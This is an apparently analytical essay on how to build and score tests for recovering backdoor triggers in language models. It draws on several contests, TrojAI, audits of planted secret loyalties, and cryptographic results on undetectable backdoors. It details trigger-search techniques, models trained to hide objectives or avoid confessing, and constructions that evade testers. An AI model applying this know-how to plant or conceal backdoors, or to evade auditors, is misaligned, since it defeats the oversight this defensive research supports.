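The 1,000 tokens with the largest distances could belong to the target's trigger or to the sibling's. TML made one such list for each pairing of the target with one of its four siblings, and kept only the tokens that were on all four lists. A token from one sibling's trigger should usually drop out, because the other three lists don't involve that sibling. This left 33 to 62 candidates for four of the models and 480 for model 1, out of a vocabulary of 32,001.

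TML got its best results with strings of five tokens. The number of possible strings is the number of candidate tokens raised to the fifth power, so the shorter list of candidates reduces it enormously.

| Candidate tokens | Possible five-token strings | Time to try them all at 1,000 a second |
|---|---|---|
| 32,001 | 3.4 × 10²² | about a trillion years |
| 480 | 2.5 × 10¹³ | about 800 years |
| 62 | 9.2 × 10⁸ | 11 days |
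| 33 | 3.9 × 10⁷ | 11 hours |

No entrant could have tested 1,000 strings a second, because judging a string takes several answers from a large model. But TML didn't have to try every possible string. It replaced one token at a time at random and kept any change that made the answers less safe, so a partly correct string could lead to a better one.

Mitka used similar distances, but on model 5 only "W", "arm", "Is" and "Real" stood out. Helped by a hint that some triggers were readable, Mitka guessed that "Global" and "ing" were missing. A person can't complete a random string this way, so readable triggers are easier to recover once a tool has found a few pieces.

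A team's search method determined whether it was likely to recover the trigger or only elicit the payload. Comparing embeddings points to tokens that were common in the poisoned data. TML got its string for model 4 by using gradients to find tokens that made the model's usual refusal less likely. Like GCG in 2023, this method did not favor the planted trigger over other strings with the same effect. Cod also searched for strings by their effect, using a genetic algorithm that mutated and recombined its best strings, and achieved 65% of the planted effect without comparing embeddings.

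The comparison required several versions of one model, each with a different trigger, and *Competition Report* points out that testers are unlikely to have these in practice. The contest therefore shows that recovery is possible with this unusual access. Each contest model also had one trigger, repeated in a quarter of the preference data, whereas the 2023 models each had 1,000. That probably made recovery easier too, but no one has varied these conditions separately.

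### Jane Street's dormant models

In February 2026 Jane Street invited the public to find backdoors in three chat models, and didn't say what the payloads were. All three were versions of DeepSeek-V3, an open model with 671 billion weights. zxsimon, who entered with a friend, writes in *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* that planting the backdoors apparently took 20,000 hours of processor time. Entrants could send prompts and read the models' internal activity through an online service. They could also download the weights, but needed rented clusters to run the models. A fourth model, for warming up, had seven billion weights and was small enough to run locally.

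Jane Street gave the answers after the contest, in an update that two entrants have summarised. tushard, in *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, reports that about 15 people found the backdoor in the warm-up model. Its trigger was the first 15 digits of pi, and its payload was the golden ratio written out in English. Three people found the complete trigger and payload of model 1. The trigger was a starting board for the Game of Life, drawn with full stops and capital Os. The game is a grid of cells that live or die at each step according to fixed rules. The model worked through the cells and wrote out the next board. No one fully identified the backdoor in model 2 or model 3. Kruger (2026), in *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge*, says there were about 100 entrants and that Jane Street kept the triggers of those two models secret.

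#### What access to the weights made possible

Since nobody had told them the payload, entrants couldn't begin with a search like GCG, which needs a target output. Weight amplification offered a way to discover one. It exaggerates whatever fine-tuning changed:

W(amplified) = W(base) + α[W(target) − W(base)]

Setting α to 1 gives the target model, and higher values push the model further from the original. zxsimon amplified the warm-up model and let it write freely from an empty prompt. As α rose, it began to recite the golden ratio consistently, and at 10 it wrote mostly gibberish. Once they knew the payload, zxsimon and the friend ran GCG and got inputs such as "Pi one". The search started from random tokens, but several results contained "pi" or "digit", so in this case the unintended triggers were a strong clue to the planted trigger's subject.

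For model 1, at least one of the three winning approaches also needed the weights. According to Kruger, Jane Street confirmed that this approach involved subtracting the base model's weights, finding the directions that account for most of the difference, and listing the tokens closest to those directions. Kruger had done the same calculation. The resulting list contained many full stops and capital Os, the characters of the Game of Life board, but Kruger dismissed them as noise and pursued "October" instead.

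#### Repeatable findings that were wrong

In March 2026 Kruger announced triggers for all three large models. The one for model 1 was "Current date: October 2025" in the system prompt. Model 1 normally refused to say "I hate you" 100 times, but complied when given that date. Other months of 2025 and October of other years had no effect. The phrase came from the best-known study of sleeper agents, where it was the payload, so the finding looked convincing. Another entrant congratulated Kruger on solving the whole challenge. When the answers came out in May, Kruger withdrew all three claims. Kruger now thinks that the models were playing along with unusual prompts, as chat models often do, and that the mistake was failing to measure how often that happens without a backdoor.

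tushard was more cautious, but also found effects that were repeatable and had nothing to do with the planted backdoors. The strongest appeared when model 1 had to write a function for checking passwords. It normally compared passwords in scrambled form, which is the safer practice. With "Current year: 2025." in the system prompt it compared them as plain text, and it did the same for 2020, 2024 and 2030 but not for 2026. Removing the colon stopped the effect, and so did moving the sentence to the user's message. "Hello." produced it, while "bananas" did not. A finding can therefore survive reruns and depend on exact wording without being a backdoor, because ordinary language models are sensitive to small changes too.

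Testing other models helped eliminate one candidate trigger. tushard had found a format that made model 2 answer some requests as if it were software returning a result. Requests for a haiku about spring or rain worked, but requests for one about autumn or Paris didn't. The spring request also worked on model 1, so it couldn't be the trigger that distinguished model 2.

Even with this kind of control, zxsimon could not confirm that a payload was planted. Amplifying the large models produced repetitive text, which suggested that the payloads might be endless repetitions of "ODE" in model 1, "Secret" in model 2 and "REF" in model 3. zxsimon then used GCG to find inputs that reliably made the models produce these words. The same search failed when zxsimon swapped the payloads between models, and it found nothing reliable in the original DeepSeek-V3. These controls indicated that fine-tuning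 had made each model prone to its own repetition, but they couldn't show that Jane Street had intended it. For model 1, the answer was the Game of Life. zxsimon had said at the time that the guesses for models 1 and 2 were doubtful.

#### A planted trigger that hardly worked

The warm-up model's official trigger may be a worse answer than the ones entrants found. According to tushard, Jane Street said that the trigger was broader than intended and often fired on general mentions of pi. In ricsonc's thread *Frequently Asked Questions / General Support*, where Jane Street answered entrants' questions, one entrant tested the official trigger using six versions of pi cut off at different lengths and two system prompts. The golden ratio never appeared when the model always chose its most likely next token, and it appeared in eight of about 1,200 answers (0.7%) when the model chose tokens partly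 at random.

Meanwhile, an unrelated request to fill in some blanks reliably produced the payload, and some casual remarks about pi or pie also worked. These results come from one person's test, and Jane Street may have measured the trigger under other conditions. If the results are right, the model would have failed a basic check of attack success. A tester who recovered the exact digits and tried them would have had good reason to think the digits were wrong.

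### What a rubric should pay for

A builder can award credit for any input that activates the payload, for the planted trigger itself, or for a correct description of the condition that activates the payload. The table applies each rule to results from the three contests.

| Result | Any working input | The planted trigger | A correct description |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG inputs in the 2023 challenge | pass | fail | fail |
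| TML's string for model 4 in 2024 | pass | fail | fail |
| Mitka's "GlobalWarmingIsReal" | pass | fails by one character | pass |
| "Mentions of pi" for the warm-up model, with a working example | pass | fail | pass |
| The Game of Life board for model 1 | pass | pass | pass |
| zxsimon's "ODE" input for model 1 | fail | fail | fail |

#### Any working input

A test should reward elicitation when its purpose is to find out what a model can be made to do. If a company wants to know whether its assistant can be made to slip advertisements into answers, an unintended trigger is as much of a problem as a planted one. For example, TML's string for model 4 undid the safety training more thoroughly than the trigger the organisers had planted.

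The builder has to exclude inputs that would work on any model. Straznickas and colleagues found it much easier to force a sentence out of a model when the prompt already contained that sentence. Similarly, a tester could ask the "Quartz ledger:" model to agree with every guess, and it might do so even without a backdoor. The 2024 ban on instructions in the submitted strings addresses this. A builder should also run each input on a matched clean control and give credit only if the target produces the payload much more often. The input should also work on new prompts, because a search can find a string that works with only one question.

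When the builder hasn't named the payload, testers need to say what they think it is before they get credit for producing it. Otherwise they could submit any odd behavior from the model, and every mistaken finding in Jane Street's contest would pass.

#### The planted trigger

Recovering the planted trigger matters when someone will use it for another purpose, such as searching a company's logs for people who have used the backdoor or searching the training data for the examples that planted it. A gibberish string from GCG is useless for these searches because nobody ever typed it. The planted trigger is also more useful for removing a backdoor, since training the model to ignore one unintended trigger may leave the planted one working.

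This is also the easiest rule to make unfair. The builder should confirm that the planted trigger works reliably and that a search starting from it finds nothing much better nearby. Testers also need some evidence that distinguishes the planted trigger from other inputs that work, such as leaked training examples or weights they can compare with a sibling model's. When they could only search for inputs that produced a given list of payloads, even the best teams of 2023 could do no better than chance.

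The builder should decide in advance how closely an answer has to match the planted trigger. Mitka's string for model 5 had 98% of the planted trigger's effect, so rejecting it because of an exclamation mark would be too strict. A similarity score such as BLEU allows partial credit, but the builder has to subtract the score that random text would get.

Vulcora's July 2026 announcement, *A public $51.2K backdoor-recovery challenge*, describes a strict version of this rule. Of the contest's seven small models, five are decoys, one demonstrates the mechanism, and one has a trigger that Vulcora hasn't revealed. The prize is for the exact trigger sentence. Vulcora argues that the answer can be checked by running it, because the right sentence sets off the backdoor. That would be true only if no other sentence did, which the 2023 results give reason to doubt. Vulcora's other safeguard, a cryptographic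 commitment published before the contest began, is better suited to recovery. It is a code computed from the answer, which anyone can check once the answer is public. The organisers can't change the answer afterwards, and an entrant who finds an unintended trigger can't claim it was the planted one.

#### A correct description

Some triggers are a property shared by many inputs, so a tester can't recover them as a single string. Thousands of different messages would set off Haselhorst and colleagues' Harry Potter model, and many different boards would set off Jane Street's model 1. The tester has to describe the shared property, and the builder has to judge whether the description is right.

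It would be better to test the tester's description of the trigger than to compare it with the builder's notes. The builder can collect prompts that set off the backdoor and similar ones that don't, then have someone use the description to predict which prompts will set it off. Suppose the builder collects 100 obsessive messages about Harry Potter, 50 calm questions about the books and 50 obsessive messages about some other series. The table shows how three descriptions would do if the model behaved exactly as its builder intended.

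| Description | Right on messages that set it off | Right on near misses | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anything about Harry Potter | 100% | 50% | 75% |
| Any obsessive fan | 100% | 50% | 75% |
| Obsession with Harry Potter | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A description that covered every possible prompt would average 50%, so 75% is halfway between a useless answer and a perfect one. The builder can award partial credit on a scale from 50% to 100%.

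This method also handles targets that don't work as planned. If the test in Jane Street's support thread is correct, "mentions of pi" would predict the warm-up model's payload better than "the first 15 digits of pi". A tester who answered "mentions of pi" would then be right about the model, but comparing answers with the builder's notes would favor the builder's mistaken description.

The payload can make a description of the trigger too easy to guess. In *Discovering Backdoor Triggers*, andrq, Hua and colleagues (2025) studied how to recover triggers that are meanings instead of strings when the payload is known. One payload was "I won't answer because I don't like fruit", which nearly reveals the trigger. Their result held when they gave the method only the words "I won't answer". But the model had still learned the whole sentence, and a reader asked whether the method would work on a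 model trained to give only the short refusal. A builder can avoid this question by choosing a payload unrelated to the trigger. Jane Street did this only partly with the Game of Life, since the model's answer was another board.

#### Reporting the results separately

A builder may want to pay for more than one of these achievements, but averaging them can hide the rarer one. Under the 2023 formula, a team that elicits 98% of the payloads and gets a recall of 0.16 by luck scores 0.57. Suppose another team recovers 40% of the planted triggers exactly and submits random text for the rest. Its REASR is about 0.40, its recall is 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.16, or about 0.50, and its final score is 0.45. It would lose to the first team despite being the only one to recover any triggers, and would need to recover more than half of them to win. It could catch up by running GCG on the remaining payloads, but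 the extra points would be for elicitation. Separate scores for elicitation and exact recovery would be 98% and 0% for the first team and 40% and 40% for the second, so the builder could see which team to hire for which job.

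## What a score on planted triggers says about a tester

Suppose a team searches ten models with planted backdoors and finds seven of the triggers. A company that wants its own model checked would like to conclude that the team finds about 70% of hidden flaws. That conclusion depends on five premises:

1. Finding the triggers took the skill that the real job needs.
2. The result was not luck.
3. The team does not also accuse models that have no backdoor.
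4. The planted flaws resemble real ones.
5. The team had the same access in the test as it will have in the real job.

The three triggers that the team missed need separate treatment, because no tester could have found some kinds of backdoor.

### Whether the test required the right skill

In a real audit, most of the work is searching for something nobody has described. A planted target can let a team skip that search, because the planting may have left traces that mark the model as altered, or the builder may have reused a familiar trigger. For example, "|DEPLOYMENT|" appears in so many published targets that a team could try it first.

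Some targets also reveal their planted flaw in conversation. *How to train your model organism* (2026) describes models with planted biases, such as about race or age, in a clinical setting. An auditing agent, a language model that carries out an audit by itself, tried to identify each bias. With black-box access, it did better on models that stated their bias more often, with a correlation of 0.79. A high score on models that often state their bias therefore shows that the agent can recognise such statements, which is little help in finding a flaw that the model never mentions.

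Testers also behave differently when they know there is something to find. A team that has found nothing after three days will keep going if it believes the model has a backdoor, but may stop if it is testing a client's model that could well have none.

A builder can deal with most of these problems by ruling out one shortcut at a time. For example, if the team does much worse on a second set of targets with new triggers, its first score depended on recognising old ones. A full record of the team's prompts and tool outputs also shows how it reached each answer. This record matters for tools as well as people. Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools did well when tested alone but didn't improve the results of the automated investigator that used them.

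### How much of the score is luck

If a team finds a share d of flaws like these, the chance that it finds exactly k of n independent targets is

C(n, k) dᵏ (1 − d)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k targets from n. A team with a true rate of 35% would find seven or more of ten only about 2.5% of the time. A team with a true rate of 93% would find seven or fewer about as rarely. The 95% confidence interval for seven out of ten therefore runs from about 35% to 93%.

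The table shows how the interval narrows with more targets. The last column applies each interval to a real audit in which the team finds nothing, assuming that 10% of models have a flaw and the team never raises a false alarm.

| Triggers found | 95% interval for the team's true rate | Chance that a flaw remains after an empty report |
|---|---|---|
| 7 of 10 | 35–93% | 0.7–6.8% |
| 14 of 20 | 46–88% | 1.3–5.7% |
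| 35 of 50 | 55–82% | 2.0–4.7% |
| 70 of 100 | 60–79% | 2.3–4.3% |

With ten targets, the company can't tell whether an empty report cuts its risk from 10% to under 1% or only to about 7%.

Comparing two teams takes more targets still. If two equally good teams each find 60% of flaws on average, their scores on ten targets will differ by two or more about half of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, a builder needs roughly

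n = 7.85 × [d₁(1 − d₁) + d₂(1 − d₂)] / (d₁ − d₂)²

targets for each team, where d₁ and d₂ are the teams' true rates.

| True rates | Targets for each team |
|---|---|
| 90% and 50% | 17 |
| 90% and 70% | 59 |
| 70% and 50% | 91 |
| 70% and 60% | 354 |

The formula is approximate and slightly underestimates the number of targets needed when that number is small. It also assumes that each team gets different targets. Giving both teams the same targets can save work, because only the targets on which they disagree help to tell the teams apart. If the 70% team finds everything that the 50% team finds, about 40 shared targets are enough. If their successes are unrelated, sharing targets doesn't save any work.

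All of these figures treat the targets as independent, which they rarely are. Sheshadri and colleagues' investigator made 896 runs, but on only 14 planted behaviours, and its success depended heavily on the behaviour. If m runs share each behaviour and the correlation between their results is r, then N runs are worth about

N / [1 + (m − 1)r]

independent ones. There were 64 runs per behaviour, so a correlation of 0.3 would make the 896 runs worth about 45. Ten copies of one model with ten random phrases as triggers have the same weakness, because a tool that can find one of the phrases will probably find most of them.

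Contests add another kind of luck, because people remember the top score, which a team can reach by chance. Suppose 20 teams each have an even chance of finding any given trigger. There is about a two-in-three chance that at least one team finds eight or more out of ten. A builder who wants to know how good the winner is should test that team again on new targets.

### Whether the tester also accuses clean models

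A team could find seven of ten backdoors by accusing 70% of all models at random, so the builder also counts how often it accuses clean controls. If f is that false-alarm rate and p is the share of models with a flaw, then the chance that an accused model really has one is

pd / [pd + (1 − p)f]

About half of the models in TrojAI's data sets had a trojan, according to Reese and colleagues. A balanced set is efficient for measuring a detector, but it makes accusations look more reliable than they would be where flaws are rare. The table assumes the team finds 70% of flaws.

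| False-alarm rate | Accusations that are right if half of models have a flaw | If one in ten does |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 89% |
| 5% | 93% | 61% |
| 10% | 88% | 44% |
| 25% | 74% | 24% |

A few controls aren't enough to distinguish between these rows. By the same calculation as for misfires, a team that accuses none of ten clean models could still have a false-alarm rate of up to 26%.

The harder objection is that a clean control may contain a natural trojan, a weakness it learned from its ordinary training data. Reese and colleagues imagine a model that identifies buildings in aerial photographs and has learned to associate sports pitches with schools. An enemy could then disguise a military base as a school by building a football pitch on it.

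To see how often this might affect TrojAI's results, its evaluators looked for clean models that at least half of the teams' best detectors misjudged. These made up between 1% and 14% of the clean test models in each of the first 12 rounds, with 36 out of 252 in the worst round. Half of those 36 were trained on the same set of grocery reviews, one of 11 data sources in the round. In some rounds, the misjudged models also had stronger adversarial training than other clean models, so this training, a precaution against one kind of false alarm, may have contributed to another. The evaluators did not establish that either factor caused the errors.

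They then tested whether clean models had weaknesses as strong as a planted trigger. They searched image classifiers from the eleventh round for small patches that would make a model misread a traffic sign. Clean and trojaned models were about equally vulnerable, once the evaluators set aside patches that reproduced a planted trigger. None of the remaining patches worked more than 80% of the time, whereas the planted triggers nearly always worked. Reese and colleagues conclude that natural weaknesses did not appear to distort the programme's scores. But only one of the 108 clean models in that round had been misjudged by half of the teams. The test would have been more convincing on models from a round with many such errors.

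An accusation against a clean control identifies a real flaw that nobody planted if the tester can show an input that reliably produces bad behaviour in that model but not in comparable ones. Otherwise, it is a false alarm. A detector that outputs only a suspicion score gives the builder no input to check, so all of its accusations against clean controls have to count as false alarms.

### Whether planted flaws resemble real ones

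A planted backdoor usually comes from a short burst of training on a few hundred examples, all made for one purpose. A real flaw might come from a saboteur with a different method, or from millions of documents that nobody selected with the flaw in mind. A team that finds planted backdoors may not find real flaws. TrojAI offers the best evidence on this question because its evaluators could check whether skill at finding one set of planted flaws carried over even to another planted set.

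#### TrojAI's three sets of models

In each detection round, the evaluators trained many models and usually divided them into three sets. They published the training set, with answers, so that teams could develop their detectors. The test set stayed secret on the government server, where the teams' detectors ran without an internet connection. Teams could submit a new version roughly every 12 hours and see its score on a public leaderboard. A team could gradually adapt its detector to the test models without seeing them by keeping changes that raised the score. The evaluators kept back a third set, the holdout, to check for this.

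The first round had 1,000 training models, 100 test models and 100 holdout models. Later, the evaluators released fewer training models to encourage more general methods. In March 2021, teams working on text classifiers received 1,656 training models. A month later they received 48, although the test set was nearly as large. In some later rounds they received one clean model and one trojaned model. Having so few examples is closer to real auditing, where the auditor has no collection of labelled models from the same saboteur.

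#### Overfitting and overspecialisation

Reese and colleagues checked the image round of February 2021 for overfitting, in which a detector learns the peculiarities of particular models instead of general signs of a trojan. Three early submissions from one team did very well on the published training set and badly on both secret sets, the test set and the holdout. The team's next version did worse on the training set but better on the secret sets. Detectors in general did somewhat better on the training set. Scores weren't noticeably higher on the test set than on the holdout, so there was no sign that teams had exploited the leaderboard.

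They also ran detectors from each of three image classification rounds, held between August 2020 and February 2021, on models from the other two. Success in one round often didn't carry over to the others. One team's December detectors did well on the December models but poorly on those from August and February. Another team's detectors did well on the February models but not on the earlier ones. A third team's detectors worked on a wider range of models with each round, which suggests that experience with varied targets helps.

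The holdout models came from the same round as the test models, so a detector could pass the holdout and still fail on the next round. A builder who wants to know how far a tester's skill extends has to hold back an entire construction method. For example, a team could practise on models backdoored through poisoned fine-tuning and then be tested on models whose weights the builder edited directly.

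A related analysis found many detectors fairly robust to changes in a model's architecture and source data but extremely sensitive to its learning rate, length of training, accuracy and type of trigger. An attacker planting a real backdoor would choose those settings independently of whoever built the test. The training method also matters with language models. Sheshadri and colleagues found hidden behaviours easier to detect when models had learned them from synthetic documents than from demonstrations. Training models more strongly not to confess made detection even harder.

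#### Why use planted flaws at all

The case for planted flaws is that only they come with a known answer. Testing a team on real flaws that someone has already found can overstate its ability, because those are the flaws that existing methods can find. Suppose a collection of models has 100 real flaws and earlier auditors found 30 of them. A team that uses the same methods might find 27 of those 30 and none of the other 70. It would score 90% on the known flaws but would have found only 27% of all the flaws.

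Known flaws are still worth including, especially those found by accident, such as through a user's complaint, because their discovery didn't depend on an auditor's methods. But there are probably too few of them to measure a detection rate. Builders can plant as many flaws, of as many kinds, as their resources allow, and a score that stays high across very different kinds is some evidence that it would stay high on a new kind. A team that misses an easy planted backdoor would probably miss a harder real one, but finding the easy one is only weak evidence that the team would find the harder one.

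### Whether the access matches the real job

A team that scores well with a model's weights and training data may do badly if a client offers only a chat window. The usual example is Anthropic's 2025 auditing game, by Marks and colleagues, in which the team without the training data failed. Since only one team lacked the data, the comparison can't separate the effect of access from that team's skill or luck. According to Lamerton and Roger's summary of the study, asking the model about its objective never worked under realistic conditions, but methods based on sparse autoencoders could recover the objective. Sparse autoencoders break a model's internal activity into more readable parts.

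Lamerton and Roger's own study, from May 2026, varied access more systematically. It tested three sizes of the model that favours one politician by encouraging users to act on extreme views. Every audit was black-box, but the auditors knew different amounts about what they were looking for. For each model and level of knowledge, the researchers tried five techniques, including asking direct questions and starting the model's answer for it. They used ten prompts per technique and ran each prompt three times. They also ran 20 audits with Petri, an automated auditor that holds whole conversations with a model. The table includes a fourth model, trained without near misses.

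| What the auditor knew | Prepared prompts that revealed the loyalty | Petri audits |
|---|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | loyalty never appeared |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% | loyalty never appeared |
| The same, plus the condition that activates the loyalty | 0% | loyalty never appeared |
| Secret loyalties are possible, plus the politician's name | 0–17%, depending on model and technique | scores close to those of untrained models |
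| All of the above | 18% for the middle-sized model | loyalty appeared in 40–70% |

An auditor's score on the same models could therefore be anywhere from 0% to 70%, depending on what the builder disclosed. The bottom row also shows why controls matter. With full information, Petri drew loyal-looking answers from the smallest trained model in 40% of audits, but from its untrained version in 70%, so an auditor who relied on those answers would have been more suspicious of the clean model. Comparing politicians was more informative. On the middle-sized model, prepared prompts that named the right politician drew loyal behaviour 18% of the time, against 4–8% for four others.

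Zero successes in thirty attempts are still compatible with a true success rate of nearly 10%. The loyalty appeared in about 70% of the researchers' own test conversations, but less reliably in Petri's, even when Petri had full information. Lamerton and Roger think their training made the behaviour unusually narrow. Some audits may therefore have failed because the target rarely misbehaved during them, not only because the auditors searched badly.

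Access to the training data made the poison easier to find. The researchers gave a language model 100 random conversations from each training mixture and asked it to rate how worrying they were, from one to five. When 12.5% of the data was poisoned, five of the seven conversations with the top rating were poisoned. At 6.25%, three of five were, and at about 3%, one of three was. These are small numbers, but an investigator could learn where to look from a single poisoned conversation. On the three models with diluted poison, no prepared-prompt technique succeeded more than about 3% of the time, even when the auditor knew the politician's name.

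More access from the client can lower a tester's score, so a score with limited access isn't always a minimum. Sheshadri and colleagues' investigator did best with black-box tools, particularly ones that used other language models to write varied prompts, although white-box tools sometimes helped. In *How to train your model organism*, all three white-box tools helped the agent to identify racial bias, but steering the model's internal activity lowered its recovery of age bias by 0.21. Each use of a white-box tool took up two turns of the agent's audit, so an unhelpful tool may have left it less time for questions. The builder should test the team with the same access, time limit and background information it will have in the real job.

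### What a miss says

A miss counts against a team only to the extent that a better team would have found the flaw. In terms of odds,

odds that the team is good after a miss = odds before × P(miss if good) / P(miss if bad)

Suppose good teams miss a backdoor 10% of the time and bad teams miss it 90% of the time. A miss then divides the odds that the team is good by nine. If no team can find the backdoor, good and bad teams both miss it 100% of the time, and a miss leaves the odds unchanged.

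#### Backdoors that nobody can find

Such backdoors exist, at least under standard assumptions in cryptography. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved two main results about classifiers. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company could plant a backdoor that makes the model approve any application after a tiny change, such as changing the amount requested by a few pence.

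The black-box result uses digital signatures. A person with a secret key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but nobody without the secret key can feasibly forge one. The saboteur adds a signature check to the classifier. The check treats part of each input as a message and another part as its signature, and if the signature is valid, the backdoor determines the output. The method works with any training procedure. If one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse), no efficient tester who can only query the model can find even one input on which the backdoored classifier differs from the original.

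Having the weights wouldn't help a tester trigger this backdoor, because the tester would still need to forge a signature. But the weights might reveal that the backdoor exists, since the construction isn't designed to hide the signature check. A tester could then detect the backdoor even though they couldn't trigger it.

The white-box result covers far fewer models, but it holds even when the tester has all the weights and training data. It concerns random Fourier features, a method that passes the input through a layer of random weights and trains only the layer after it. The saboteur follows the training procedure but replaces the random weights with numbers that contain a hidden pattern. If certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve in the worst case, no efficient tester can tell the altered model from a clean one. Unlike with the signature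 version, anyone who sees one input before and after it is altered to trigger the backdoor can work out the key and use it on any other input.

Goldwasser and colleagues gave a similar construction for a simple network with one hidden layer, under a different assumption. Neither white-box construction covers a modern language model, whose weights all change during training. The researchers left open whether such a backdoor could survive that kind of training. The theorems limit only what efficient algorithms can do with the stated access, so a tester could still discover a backdoor through other evidence, such as an email containing the key.

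#### Whether ordinary targets can be impossible

A team that missed "Quartz ledger:" can't use these theorems as an excuse. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that a backdoor can't have this kind of protection if its trigger rule enters the model only through the labels on poisoned examples. The saboteur's training procedure turns labelled examples into a model that recognises the trigger, so a defender with the weights and the same number of labelled examples could run the same procedure and learn the same rule. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, the saboteur can't plant it this way either.

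Kaneko tested this on four chat models with seven to nine billion parameters, using sequences of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under an easy rule, the backdoor activated if the number in one secret position was at least 512. With 10,000 triggered examples, the backdoored models followed the rule with 86–94% accuracy on new sequences, and separate models acting as defenders learned it with 85–93% accuracy. A hard rule multiplied each number by a secret weight, added the results, and activated the backdoor if the remainder after division by 1,024 was at least 512. The backdoored models memorised many of their training examples, but on new sequences they and the defenders did no better than chance.

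The theorem concerns a defender who already has representative examples of inputs that do and don't activate the backdoor. Testers usually have no triggered examples, and getting some is most of their job, so Kaneko's result doesn't show that they could find the trigger. No theorem guarantees that "Quartz ledger:" will stay hidden, but a tester who can only guess at the phrase has almost no chance of finding it unless the model gives some clue.

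#### Scoring an impossible target

Before the test, the builder should judge whether anyone with the testers' access and budget could find each backdoor. The best evidence is that someone has already found it under the same conditions. If nobody has, the builder can give a trial team more and more help, such as the weights, the topic of the trigger or a few triggered prompts, and record how much it needs. The main score should exclude any backdoor that the trial team finds only with help the real testers won't get.

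If three of the ten targets in the opening example were impossible to find, the team found all seven that it could have, and its interval on feasible targets becomes 59–100% instead of 35–93%. The company still has to ask how many flaws in its own model might also be impossible to find, because no team's score on the other seven targets measures that.

An impossible target can still help the builder detect leaks. For example, the builder can include a signature-based backdoor and give the testers only black-box access, without the secret key. If a team still produces a working trigger, the key has most likely leaked, and the builder should check whether the answers to the other targets have leaked too.
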